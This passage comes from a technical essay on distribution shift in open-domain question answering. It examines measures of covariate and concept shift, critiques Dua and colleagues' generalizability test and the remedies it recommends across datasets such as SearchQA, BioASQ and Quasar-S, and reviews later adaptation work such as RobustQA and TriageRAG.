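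| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The study's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. A response that is only slightly worse each time would lose every comparison. The effect of time is small, with the oracle winning about 54% of comparisons when ties are excluded, although both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and test became longer.

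The amount of shift does not predict the losses across the three kinds of change. Prompts from different user groups are more alike than prompts from different months, yet the shifted model loses twice as often in the user-group comparison. One possible reason is that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. The oracle trains on prompts from the same group of users as the test prompts, so it may have seen near-copies of them, as in the random splits that Lewis and colleagues examined, even though Seegmiller and Preum excluded the test prompts themselves. In the comparison over time, both models train on prompts from all kinds of users, so the oracle's advantage from near-copies should be smaller.

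Seegmiller and Preum call the shift covariate, but they measured only the prompts. WildChat's responses came from several OpenAI models over 13 months, so the same prompt may have received a different kind of response later. If so, p(y|x) changed too, and the shift over time is a full shift. The study covers general chat in English, such as requests for stories and image descriptions, where most prompts have no single correct answer.

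### Claims about type without the training data

If a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers cannot compare p_s(x) with p_t(x), so they cannot tell no shift from covariate shift, or label shift from full shift. They can sometimes still tell whether the correct answer has changed, because it depends on facts about the world. A person's birthplace does not change, so a closed-book model that gets it wrong on a new benchmark faces either no shift or a covariate shift, provided the reference answer is right. If the UK has changed its prime minister since the training data ended, a question about the current one involves a label shift or a full shift, whatever else the training data contained. This argument assumes that the developer's stated cutoff date is correct and that nobody has updated the model since.

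A cutoff date can also rule out a leak, because questions written after it cannot be in the training data. The data may still contain older questions that closely resemble them.

When a fine-tuning set is public, as in LENS, researchers can identify the type of shift between it and the test set if they also check the outputs. This doesn't identify the shift between the pretraining data and the test set. Researchers can compare two public datasets without a model, for example by having the same group of people answer questions from both.

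Claims about answer conventions are the hardest to support. A large undisclosed corpus probably contains some answers like "in southwest Atlanta, Georgia" and others like "Atlanta", in unknown proportions. Nobody outside the company can say whether NewsQA's convention differs from the source's, because the source has several. This matters less if the prompt states how long the answer should be.

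## How the type of shift is measured

Researchers have to compare p(x) and p(y|x) to identify the type of shift between two datasets. Comparing p(x) is often easy. They can train a classifier to predict which dataset a question and passage came from, and if it does better than chance on new examples, the inputs differ.

Comparing p_s(y|x) with p_t(y|x) is much harder, because the comparison is defined only for inputs that can occur in both datasets. Two question-answering datasets hardly ever contain the same question with the same passage.

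### Why the usual measure of a changed rule breaks down

When an output has two possible values, such as short and long, a common measure of the change in the rule is the average gap between the two conditional probabilities. If f_s(x) and f_t(x) are the probabilities of a short answer in source and target, the average over target inputs is

E_t |f_s(x) − f_t(x)|.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this number can be arbitrary when the supports differ. Suppose 25% of the questions in a target are "when" questions, which always have short answers, and the who/why source has no "when" questions. f_s(when) only has to give the right joint probability when multiplied by p_s(when). Since p_s(when) is 0, any value from 0 to 1 will do. If f_s(when) is 1, these questions add nothing to the average, and if it is 0,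 they add 0.25. Collecting more source data can't determine f_s(when), because the source never produces a "when" question.

Averaging over source inputs would avoid the problem in this example, because every source question also occurs in the target. It doesn't help with SQuAD and NewsQA, because each has inputs that the other lacks.

### Pairing similar inputs

Chen and Xia's replacement uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Moving an amount of probability from outcome a to outcome b costs that amount times d(a,b), a chosen distance between the outcomes. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

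W(P,Q) = min over γ of Σ γ(a,b) d(a,b),

where γ(a,b) is the amount moved from a to b.

For example, 90% of "who" questions have short answers in the who/why source, and 40% do in the label-shifted target. Half of the probability therefore has to move from "short" to "long". If the distance between these two labels is 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. If it is instead the difference between their typical lengths, such as 3 and 14 words, the Wasserstein distance is 5.5.

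Chen and Xia use the distance twice. They first find the cheapest plan γ* for turning the source inputs into the target inputs, which pairs each source input with target inputs that resemble it. Then they compare the answers within each pair and average over the plan:

concept shift = Σ γ*(x_s,x_t) W(p_s(y|x_s), p_t(y|x_t)).

Each conditional distribution is now evaluated only at inputs from its own dataset, so every term is defined. An extra term with a small weight β favours plans that spread probability over many pairs and ensures there is only one best plan. If the inputs have the same distribution in both datasets and β is 0, each input is paired with itself and the formula gives the usual measure.

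If p(x) has changed, the new measure can be large even though the rule is the same, so a positive value is not evidence of label shift. In the covariate-shifted who/why target, the share of "who" questions falls from 80% to 20%. The plan therefore has to pair "who" questions that make up 60% of the source with "why" questions in the target. The probability of a short answer is 0.9 for "who" questions and 0.3 for "why" questions, a difference of 0.6. With β close to 0, the concept shift is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the usual measure gives 0.

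Chen and Xia wanted the measure for a different purpose, which was to limit how badly a model can do on the target. They proved that

target error ≤ source error + A × covariate shift + B × concept shift,

where the covariate shift is the cost of the plan for the inputs (with the extra term), and A and B depend on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change. The limit holds however the total is divided between the last two terms.

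To estimate the concept shift from data, they replace each distance between answer distributions by the distance between the two recorded answers:

Σ γ*(x_i,x_j) d(y_i,y_j), summed over source examples i and target examples j.

This estimate is too high when the same input can have several answers. Suppose source and target are identical and the plan pairs "who" with "who" and "why" with "why". Two "who" questions still have answers of different lengths 18% of the time, and two "why" questions 42% of the time. The estimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.23, although the true shift is 0. The 2026 version, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, tests this bias on artificial data with a true shift of 1.0. The estimate was about 1.14 when the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 2.45 when it was 2. The bias disappears when each input has only one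 possible answer, and many benchmark questions come close to this.

Neither version tests the method on language. The 2026 paper applies it to enzyme stability, coloured digits and pictures of objects in different styles. On the enzymes, the estimated limit was only slightly above most of the actual errors, and the paper attributes the models' failures to a large concept shift between enzyme families. On the pictures, the limit was further above the error but rose and fell with it.

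Question answering would be difficult for the estimator because its guarantee assumes that similar inputs have similar answers. "Where was Forrest killed?" and "When was Forrest killed?" are nearly the same input but have no answer in common. If d is 1 − F1, the answers to most pairs of different questions are close to 1 apart, so the estimate would be high even for two random halves of SQuAD. Researchers could use a coarser output, such as the length or type of the answer, but they would then detect only changes in that output.

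### Splitting a fall in score

Another approach measures how much a change in the rule costs a particular model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare a model's errors in the source and the target over a shared mix of inputs. An input is common in this mix only if it is common in both datasets:

s(x) ∝ p_s(x) p_t(x) / (p_s(x) + p_t(x)).

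An input missing from either dataset has s(x) = 0, so the comparison never uses an undefined probability. The full-shift target of the who/why example illustrates the method. "Who" questions make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so the shared mix is half "who" and half "why". The table shows the fixed model's error rate for each combination that the method uses.

| Mix of questions | Source's answering rule | Target's answering rule |
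|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.14 | |
| Shared | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Target | | 0.36 |

The error rises from 0.14 to 0.36, and this increase of 0.22 has three parts:

- Moving from the source mix to the shared mix adds 0.06, because "why" questions are less predictable.
- Changing the rule while keeping the shared mix adds 0.25.
- Moving from the shared mix to the target mix takes away 0.09, because the questions whose rule changed are rare in the target.

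The shared mix cannot be sampled directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the examples they have. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. They then weight each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. In the example, the classifier gives a "who" question a 20% chance of being from the target and a "why" question 80%. "Who" questions make up 80% of the source and "why" questions 20%, so weighting makes them equally common (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8).

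Cai and colleagues tested the method on a drop in accuracy whose cause they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded characteristics have a different chance of employment there. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the loss to the change in p(y|x), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in the mix of inputs. When Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

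The result also depends on the representation of the input. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images. The source images were taken before 2013 and the target images from 2016 on. One network was trained in the ordinary way. The other, called DANN, was also trained to make its internal representations of source and target images hard to tell apart. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when x is the network's own representation.

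| Source of the loss | Ordinary network | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs, source to shared | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Answering rule | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Mix of inputs, shared to target | 4.6 | 1.5 |

The two networks' performance dropped by about the same amount on the same images. The ordinary network's drop appears to be due entirely to covariate shift, while most of DANN's appears to be due to a change in the relationship between images and labels. By making the two sets of images look alike, DANN probably merged images that needed different labels.

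Cai and colleagues say their method doesn't apply directly to an F1 score because it needs a loss averaged over examples. This limitation applies to the F1 used for classifiers, but in reading comprehension F1 is an average of scores for single questions, so 1 − F1 can be used as the loss.

The shared mix is a bigger obstacle. Cai and colleagues note that the split is invalid if the supports don't overlap, and a classifier could easily tell a SQuAD paragraph of 120 words from a NewsQA article of 709. Suppose it gives 990 of 1,000 SQuAD examples a 1% chance of coming from NewsQA and the other ten a 50% chance. Those ten would carry about a third of the total weight, so the estimate for the rule would depend heavily on the few SQuAD examples that look like news.

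Researchers can also replace x with a simpler feature, such as the type of answer a question asks for. Miller and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether the mix of answer types explained the losses on Amazon reviews. Two datasets overlap much more in a simple feature than in whole passages. But the middle part of the split then includes every difference the feature leaves out, such as harder text, so it no longer isolates a change in p(a|q,c).

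### The generalizability test

Dua and colleagues designed their generalizability test for cases with about 100 labelled target examples, too few to train a target model. They run the source retriever and the source reader on these examples and measure how far each is from guessing at random. They treat the source model as a Bayesian prior, which training on target data would update. If this prior is already informative about the target, the model should need little further training. Their example of an uninformative prior is a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability.

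1. Pool the passages that belong to the target examples. For each question, score every passage in the pool with Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, and divide each score by the total to get probabilities: R(q,c) / Σ R(q,c_k).
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance from these probabilities to the uniform distribution, and to the distribution that gives the correct passage a probability of 1. Average each distance over the questions. If the retriever is further from uniform than from correct, the input distributions count as matching.
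3. Pool the answers to the target examples. For each question, calculate how likely the reader is to generate each answer in the pool, given the passages for that question. The likelihood of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). Divide by the total to get probabilities.
4. Measure the average distance from these probabilities to uniform.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on 100 source examples, and subtract the target's distance from the source's. If the result is close to 0 or negative, the output distributions count as matching.

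The two results together give the type:

| | Reader result near or below 0 | Reader result above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever further from uniform | No shift | Label shift |
| Retriever further from correct | Covariate shift | Full shift |

The source is needed as a reference because the reader's distribution over answers was always closer to uniform than to the correct distribution, even on source examples. Dua and colleagues suggest this is because the retriever was trained to separate right passages from wrong ones but the reader was not trained to do the same with answers, and because every answer in the pool is a grammatical phrase, so none is very improbable.

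The table shows step 2 for a pool of four passages, each a distance of 1 from the others. Dua and colleagues do not state which distance they used.

| Probability of correct passage | Probabilities of the others | Distance from uniform | Distance from correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

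The retriever passes only in the first row, where it is confident and correct. The reader's result does not depend on the distance from correct, so it would be the same for the first two rows.

### The verdicts on six datasets

Dua and colleagues tested six of their seven targets. The reader's distance from uniform on the source was 0.2925.

| Target | Retriever, from uniform | Retriever, from correct | Difference | Reader, from uniform | Source minus target | Type |
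|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 0.804 | 0.187 | 0.617 | 0.299 | −0.006 | No shift |
| BioASQ | 0.648 | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.116 | 0.177 | Label shift |
| Quasar-T | 0.598 | 0.396 | 0.202 | 0.123 | 0.169 | Label shift |
| Quasar-S | 0.166 | 0.836 | −0.670 | 0.216 | 0.077 | Covariate shift |
| NewsQA | 0.399 | 0.596 | −0.197 | 0.113 | 0.180 | Full shift |
| CliCR | 0.060 | 0.945 | −0.885 | 0.057 | 0.235 | Full shift |

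For Quasar-S, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about software, the retriever's result is 0.1658 − 0.8355 = −0.6697. Its predictions were nearly as uncertain as random guessing, so the inputs count as different. The reader's result is 0.2925 − 0.2158 = 0.0767. Dua and colleagues treat this as close to 0, so the outputs count as matching and Quasar-S has covariate shift.

### What the retriever's score leaves out

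The distribution of the input, a question with its context, has two factors:

p(q,c) = p(q) p(c|q).

The retriever's probabilities cover only the second factor, the passages for a given question. Dua and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out p(q) because it is constant for any one question, but it is not constant between datasets, and a change in which questions people ask is the simplest form of covariate shift. If the share of "who" questions fell from 80% to 20% and the retriever's confidence in its passages were the same for every question, the result would not change.

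SearchQA is probably a case of this. It is classified as "no shift", yet its questions are *Jeopardy!* clues and most of the source questions are Google queries. A simple classifier could probably separate the two almost perfectly, so by the definitions SearchQA must be covariate or full shift. The same goes for BioASQ and Quasar-T, because label shift requires p(x) to stay the same and biomedical questions about PubMed abstracts are clearly not distributed like Wikipedia questions.

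The retriever also has a much easier task in the test than in real use. It chooses among the passages from about 100 examples, while the real collection for BioASQ has 30 million documents. This may be why the test results don't follow the retriever's actual performance. The table compares the two halves of the test with the scores of the same retriever and of a source reader using BM25's passages.

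| Target | Retriever's test result | Retriever's Acc@100 | Reader's test result | Reader's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 0.617 | 63.0 | −0.006 | 34.6 |
| BioASQ | 0.303 | 50.4 | 0.177 | 45.3 |
| Quasar-T | 0.202 | 54.7 | 0.169 | 34.9 |
| Quasar-S | −0.670 | 50.3 | 0.077 | 10.2 |
| NewsQA | −0.197 | 12.5 | 0.180 | 18.5 |
| CliCR | −0.885 | 23.8 | 0.235 | 6.1 |

The retriever found an answer string about equally often on BioASQ and Quasar-S, but it clearly passed the test on BioASQ and clearly failed it on Quasar-S. Acc@100 may overstate the retriever's performance on Quasar-S, because the answers are names of software topics that occur in many Stack Overflow posts. The NewsQA result is harder to explain. The retriever had by far its lowest Acc@100 there, yet it came closer to passing than on Quasar-S or CliCR.

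Step 2 requires knowing which passage is correct. Dua and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper that SearchQA, Quasar-S and Quasar-T have no annotated correct passages, but they do not explain what they used instead. They also found that many passages containing the answer string, which would be the obvious substitute, don't answer the question.

### Confident and wrong

The reader's half of the test measures only confidence, so a reader that gives 70% to a wrong answer is as far from uniform as one that gives 70% to the right answer. On Quasar-S, the reader was almost as confident as on the source, so the output distributions count as matching, but its F1 was 10.2, compared with about 46 on Natural Questions. The passages are not the main cause of the low score, because a reader trained on Quasar-S reached 61.8 with BM25 passages.

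Some of the reader's loss on Quasar-S may come from how answers are written and scored. Every answer in Quasar-S is a Stack Overflow tag, such as "linear-programming". The usual scoring program deletes punctuation, which turns the tag into "linearprogramming", so a reader that answers "linear programming" gets no credit. If Dua and colleagues used this program, some of the loss comes from a change in which answer strings count as right. That would be a change in p(a|q,c), which is inconsistent with classifying the shift as covariate.

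BioASQ is the opposite case. The source reader's F1 there was 45.3, nearly the same as on Natural Questions, but the test classifies BioASQ's output distribution as changed. F1 is only a rough guide, since datasets differ in difficulty and Dua and colleagues' figures vary between experiments (45.3 and 38.9 for BioASQ, 18.5 and 6.4 for NewsQA). Still, the reader was about equally accurate on SearchQA and Quasar-T, yet the test classifies the output distribution as changed for Quasar-T but not for SearchQA.

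The length of the answers can also affect the result. If every token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of two tokens has a likelihood of 0.25 and one of six tokens has 0.016. A pool that mixes long and short answers therefore gives a distribution far from uniform even if the reader ignores the question. Two datasets could get different results only because their mixes of answer lengths differ.

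Low confidence also has several possible causes. If the passages a reader receives don't contain the answer, its confidence should be low. The two targets classified as full shift, NewsQA and CliCR, are also the two from which Dua and colleagues removed the document that belonged to each question. The reader's low confidence could therefore be correct, and it isn't evidence that people would choose a different answer from the same document.

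### No stated threshold

According to the decision tree, the outputs match if the reader's result is about 0 or less, and differ if it is greater than 0. Dua and colleagues don't say how far above 0 still counts as "about 0". They count 0.077 for Quasar-S as a match and 0.169 for Quasar-T as a difference, so any threshold between these two numbers reproduces their verdicts. Other thresholds would change several of them:

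| Threshold | SearchQA | BioASQ | Quasar-T | Quasar-S | NewsQA | CliCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No shift | Label | Label | Full | Full | Full |
| 0.10 | No shift | Label | Label | Covariate | Full | Full |
| 0.20 | No shift | No shift | No shift | Covariate | Covariate | Full |

The choice matters most for Quasar-S, the only example of covariate shift among the six. Someone who applies the test to a new dataset and gets a reader result of 0.12 cannot decide between two types. Dua and colleagues also give no standard errors, so the likely variation between samples of 100 examples is unknown.

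COLIEE, the set of yes/no questions on Japanese law, is missing from the results, and Dua and colleagues don't explain why. The test would not suit it anyway. With two possible answers a distance of 1 apart, a distribution can be at most 0.5 from uniform, even if the reader is certain of its answer, while with 100 possible answers the limit is 0.99. The source's 0.2925 is therefore not a fair reference for COLIEE.

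### Compatible and equal

In the 2022 preprint of the study, Dua and colleagues explain that p_s ≈ p_t in the test means that source and target are compatible, not necessarily equal. They also write that determining the type of shift was "quite challenging". The version published in 2023 leaves out both remarks, though it still describes the test as a way to find out whether the source model is compatible with a target.

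Many of the objections are weaker under this reading. "No shift" for SearchQA would mean that the source retriever usually favoured the right passage among those in the pool, and that the source reader was as confident as on its own data. Both can be true even if the dataset's questions look nothing like the source's. This information is also reasonable to want before deciding whether to pay for labels, because a model that does no better than guessing on 100 examples will probably need more help than a confident one. The test would still miss a model that is confident in wrong answers.

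The four types of shift are relations between two datasets, but compatibility also depends on the model. A better retriever could therefore move a target from covariate shift to no shift, or from full shift to label shift, without any change to either dataset. This could realistically happen with Quasar-S. BM25, which was not trained on the source, found an answer string in its top 100 passages for 83% of the questions, compared with 50% for the dense retriever used in the test.

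Researchers can also use the same 100 labelled examples to identify the type of shift in the strict sense. A classifier trained to separate source inputs from target inputs tests whether p(q,c) has changed, and it needs no answers. To test whether p(a|q,c) has changed, researchers can ask people who have learned the source's conventions to answer the target questions from the correct passages, as Miller and colleagues did with the Amazon reviews. With only 100 examples, this second test can detect only a large change.

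## Whether the type of shift predicts which remedy works

The generalizability test is worth running only if its verdict helps someone decide what to do about a shift. Dua and colleagues say that it does, and their abstract calls the type of shift "predictive" of which remedies will work. Their prediction has three parts:

- With no shift, no remedy helps much, because the source model already handles the target.
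- With covariate or label shift, zero-shot augmentation works. This adds generated training data for the target domain, made without any labelled target examples.
- With full shift, the model needs few-shot augmentation, in which a handful of labelled target examples guide the generation, or else people have to annotate target data.

The part about label shift is odd. Going by the definitions alone, zero-shot augmentation should help with covariate shift but not with label shift, because unlabelled target text contains no information about a changed answering rule. The generated data would still pair questions with answers by the source's rule.

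### Three ways to make training data

Two of the three methods are zero-shot. Both start from the target's passages and sample names and other entities from them, evenly across entity types.

For generated questions, a model trained on the source data takes a target passage and one entity in it, and writes a question that the entity answers. For fill-in-the-blank questions, a program removes the entity from a sentence in the target corpus, uses the rest of the sentence as the question, and searches for passages that match it. The fill-in-the-blank method takes much less compute because it needs no question generator. Dua and colleagues added each kind of data to the source data and trained a retriever and a reader on the mixture.

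For the few-shot method, they gave a 540-billion-parameter language model eight examples from the target and had it summarize a passage in one sentence. From an abstract about Herceptin, for example, it wrote that the breast cancer drug has also been used against prostate cancer. Blanking out part of such a sentence turns it into a question. They asked for sentences because condensing a passage was easier for the model than writing something that fitted both a passage and a given answer.

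A filter removed sentences that contained a number, repeated no part of the passage or shared too few words with it. In samples of 20 per dataset, more than 70% of the remaining sentences were correct. One published example gives the wrong year for Charles Dow's founding of *The Wall Street Journal*, 1882 instead of 1889. The filter should have removed this sentence anyway because it contains a number.

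Unlike the other two methods, the few-shot method uses target examples and a far larger model, so either could explain any advantage it has. Running the large model on the same passages without target examples would separate the two effects, but Dua and colleagues don't report doing this.

### What each remedy added

The table gives the reader's F1 scores from the 2022 preprint, which reports more decimal places than the published version. The source reader uses passages retrieved by BM25.

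| Target | Type | Source reader | Fill-in-the-blank | Generated questions | Few-shot sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | No shift | 34.60 | 38.80 | 37.27 | 37.65 |
| BioASQ | Label | 45.38 | 49.41 | 46.43 | 50.64 |
| Quasar-T | Label | 34.92 | 41.99 | 44.73 | 45.86 |
| Quasar-S | Covariate | 10.24 | 21.79 | 17.47 | 34.19 |
| NewsQA | Full | 18.57 | 21.20 | 12.71 | 23.37 |
| CliCR | Full | 6.13 | 7.34 | 10.56 | 19.42 |
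| COLIEE | Not tested | 46.79 | 54.17 | 62.38 | 61.11 |

The next table averages the gains by type, taking the better of the two zero-shot methods for each dataset.

| Type | Datasets | Zero-shot gain | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1 | 4.20 | 3.05 |
| Label | 2 | 6.92 | 8.10 |
| Covariate | 1 | 11.55 | 23.95 |
| Label and covariate together | 3 | 8.46 | 13.38 |
| Full | 2 | 3.53 | 9.05 |

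Dua and colleagues report zero-shot gains of about 8.5 points for label and covariate shift and 3.5 for full shift, which match these averages. They also report a few-shot gain of 12.1 for full shift, but their scores give only about 9. Elsewhere in the paper, the source reader scores 6.4 on NewsQA instead of 18.6. The lower score does not explain the discrepancy, because using it would give a gain of about 15.

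The prediction partly holds. The full-shift datasets gained much more from few-shot than from zero-shot augmentation, and SearchQA gained the least from few-shot augmentation. The label-shift and covariate-shift datasets gained more from zero-shot augmentation, on average, than the full-shift ones. This is still true if one method is used throughout, as someone with a new dataset would have to do. Fill-in-the-blank questions added 7.6 points for label and covariate shift and 1.9 for full shift. Generated questions added 6.0 points for label and covariate shift but lowered the full-shift average by 0.7, because they lowered the NewsQA score by 5.9.

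Other parts of the pattern do not hold. According to a figure caption in the paper, full shift benefits most from few-shot augmentation, but Quasar-S, which has covariate shift, had by far the largest few-shot gain. BioASQ, which has label shift, gained 4.0 points from the better zero-shot method, slightly less than SearchQA (4.2), which has no shift, and CliCR (4.4), which has full shift. The high zero-shot average for label and covariate shift comes from the two Quasar datasets.

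Six datasets are also too few to test a rule about four types of shift. No shift and covariate shift have only one dataset each, so the effect of the type can't be separated from the peculiarities of *Jeopardy!* clues or Stack Overflow tags. There are ten ways to split the five shifted datasets into a group of three and a group of two, and in two of them the group of three leads in zero-shot gains by at least as much as in the observed split.

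The shift type of Quasar-S also depends on a threshold that Dua and colleagues don't state. If Quasar-S counted as full shift, the average zero-shot gains would be nearly equal, at 6.9 points for label shift and 6.2 for full shift. The few-shot gains would then fit the prediction better, at 8.1 points for label shift and 14.0 for full shift.

### How much there was to gain

A reader close to the best achievable score can't gain much from any remedy. Dua and colleagues also trained readers on each target's own data, which gives a rough idea of that score. The table below shows how much of the gap between the source reader and the target-trained reader each remedy closed. The paper defines its two kinds of target-trained reader inconsistently. The table uses the lower scores, which fit a reader given passages retrieved by BM25.

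| Target | Type | Source reader | Trained on target | Gap | Closed by zero-shot | Closed by few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | No shift | 34.6 | 60.3 | 25.7 | 16% | 12% |
| BioASQ | Label | 45.4 | 55.9 | 10.5 | 38% | 50% |
| Quasar-T | Label | 34.9 | 54.5 | 19.6 | 50% | 56% |
| Quasar-S | Covariate | 10.2 | 61.8 | 51.6 | 22% | 46% |
| NewsQA | Full | 18.6 | 30.6 | 12.0 | 22% | 40% |
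| CliCR | Full | 6.1 | 34.5 | 28.4 | 16% | 47% |

Few-shot augmentation closed between 40% and 56% of the gap on all five shifted datasets, whatever their type of shift. Quasar-S gained 24 points and NewsQA 5, mainly because the gap on Quasar-S was four times as large. BioASQ and NewsQA have different types of shift but nearly equal gaps, and they gained 5.3 and 4.8 points. Zero-shot augmentation closed more of the gap under label shift than under the other types, which is the opposite of what the definitions suggest. This is probably because the test assigns label shift based on the reader's confidence, not on whether the correct answers have changed.

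These shares are rough. The source reader's scores on BioASQ and NewsQA differ between experiments, and with the lower scores the few-shot method would have closed about 70% of both gaps. A target-trained reader's score isn't a strict upper limit either. On COLIEE it scored 56.9, below the few-shot method's 61.1, probably because COLIEE has only 886 training questions. COLIEE's test set has only 116 questions. Always giving the more common of the two answers scores about 51 on it, and the few-shot reader's 10-point lead over that baseline is only about two standard errors.

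Gains on SearchQA were small, as Dua and colleagues predicted, but not for the reason they gave, which was that the source model already captures the target's distribution. A reader trained on SearchQA's own questions scored nearly 26 points higher, so the source reader had much room to improve, and training on the generated data did not close the gap. The 540-billion-parameter model, answering without any passages, scored 61.5 on SearchQA and 55.3 on Quasar-T, better than any of the adapted readers. The best remedy on those two datasets was a larger model that had already learned more trivia. On BioASQ the same model scored 32.0, well below the source reader. SearchQA and BioASQ have different types of shift, but Quasar-T has the same type as BioASQ and needed the same remedy as SearchQA.

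Someone with the 100 labelled examples that the test requires could use them to score the remedies directly. The standard error of an average F1 over 100 questions can be as high as 5 points, so this would detect a gain as large as the one on Quasar-S but not one as small as the one on BioASQ. It would also require training a reader for each remedy, which the generalizability test avoids.

### The test's better half

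The test predicted gains better for the retriever. Its first half checks whether the source retriever favours the right passages, and is positive if it does. The table compares that result with the change in the retriever's Acc@100 from adding the few-shot sentences. It also shows how far the source retriever trailed BM25, which needs no training.

| Target | Retriever's test result | BM25's lead | Few-shot gain |
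|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 0.617 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| BioASQ | 0.303 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Quasar-T | 0.202 | 15.8 | 0.7 |
| NewsQA | −0.197 | 38.7 | 10.2 |
| Quasar-S | −0.670 | 32.7 | 21.6 |
| CliCR | −0.885 | 21.2 | 5.2 |

The three datasets with a positive result gained a point or less, and the three with a negative result gained at least 5. A random split into two groups of three would separate them this cleanly, and in the right direction, one time in 20. BM25's lead separates the same datasets just as well, and measuring it requires only running two retrievers on the labelled questions. (COLIEE, which the test left out, breaks that pattern. BM25 led by 9.2 points there and the gain was 8.8.)

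BM25 would have been a better remedy than any of the augmentations. On all seven datasets it found the answer more often than the retriever trained on few-shot sentences did, by margins from 0.3 points on COLIEE to nearly 29 on NewsQA. But keyword search may not always be better, because newer dense retrievers are more robust.

### Eight domains without types

*RobustQA* (Han, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tested open-domain systems in eight domains. Annotators marked short answers in documents on finance, lifestyle, recreation, technology, science and writing, and SearchQA and BioASQ supplied the other two. The reader models were trained on Natural Questions. Some were first pretrained on up to 20 million tokens of unlabelled text from the target domain, which is another zero-shot remedy. The table gives F1 scores. Atlas and Flan-T5 are language models with 11 billion parameters, and BERT-base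 is about a hundredth of that size.

| Reader | Natural Questions | Average of 8 domains | SearchQA | BioASQ | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 49.4 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| BERT-base, pretrained on target text | 49.3 | 21.0 | 43.5 | 30.6 | 10.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 57.6 | 35.5 | 77.2 | 47.0 | 18.9 |
| Atlas | 62.4 | 37.3 | 78.5 | 45.3 | 21.3 |

Pretraining on target text added 2.2 points on average. It added 2.2 on BioASQ but only 0.2 on SearchQA, the smallest gain of the eight. This is consistent with the finding of no shift for SearchQA, though two datasets are weak evidence. But Atlas, a larger model, raised SearchQA's score by 35 points, so the larger model helped most on the dataset where target text helped least, as in Dua and colleagues' results.

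Even Atlas scored 25 points lower in the new domains than on Natural Questions. Han and colleagues describe this as a gap relative to in-domain training, but they trained no reader on any of the eight domains, so some of the gap may be due to harder tests. Part of it comes from longer reference answers, which average 9.4 words in the finance set and 2.3 in Natural Questions.

Mismatched lengths became a bigger problem as models began to write longer answers. For *RAG-QA Arena*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore had annotators merge the short answers into paragraphs, which average 69 words in the finance set. They also had language models judge which of two answers was better. The judges preferred the best model's answers to the human ones 41.3% of the time. A system that loses 25 points of F1 in a new domain may be giving good answers in the wrong format.

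Han, Qi and colleagues also found that broader source data helped. They trained the same re-ranking model, which reorders BM25's results, separately on Natural Questions and on MS MARCO, a larger set of real search queries. The Natural Questions version scored 6.2 points higher than the MS MARCO version on Natural Questions, but 6.7 points lower in the other domains. Choosing the broader source requires no knowledge of the target or the type of shift.

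### Adaptation since 2025

More recent systems also generate their own training data. In *SimRAG* (2024), a language model writes questions about unlabelled passages from a specialized domain and trains on those whose source passage the retriever can find. *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) adds a diagnosis, which makes it the study closest to testing whether a diagnosis can be used to choose the remedy.

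Their model answers each generated question four times without passages and four times with the top five. This sorts the questions into four groups:

- The model knows the answer without passages.
- It needs the passages and uses them correctly.
- The passages contain the answer, but the model gets it wrong.
- The model doesn't know the answer, and the retriever missed it.

Each group gets its own share of the training data. If the retriever missed the answer, the model trains to answer correctly despite the unhelpful passages. The groups describe where a system fails, not how two datasets differ, so they are not types of shift.

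The table gives average accuracy, mostly on multiple-choice questions, for Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. With random selection, the models train on the same pool of generated questions without the questions being sorted.

| Method | Medicine, 4B | Science, 4B | Computer science, 4B | Computer science, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 52.3 | 87.4 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 61.7 | 85.3 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
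| SimRAG | 63.7 | 85.7 | 61.8 | 65.7 |
| Random selection | 64.2 | 87.5 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| TriageRAG | 64.8 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 70.1 |

Sorting the questions beat random selection by 0.1 to 0.7 points with the smaller model and by 2.3 points with the larger one. Most of the advantage over SimRAG came from keeping questions whose passage the retriever missed, which random selection also does. SimRAG's filter removes these questions, so the model never trains on unhelpful passages and learns to rely on whatever it receives. When Varshney and Yadav inserted the correct passage into those examples, accuracy in computer science fell from 68.2% to 61.9%, about the same as SimRAG's.

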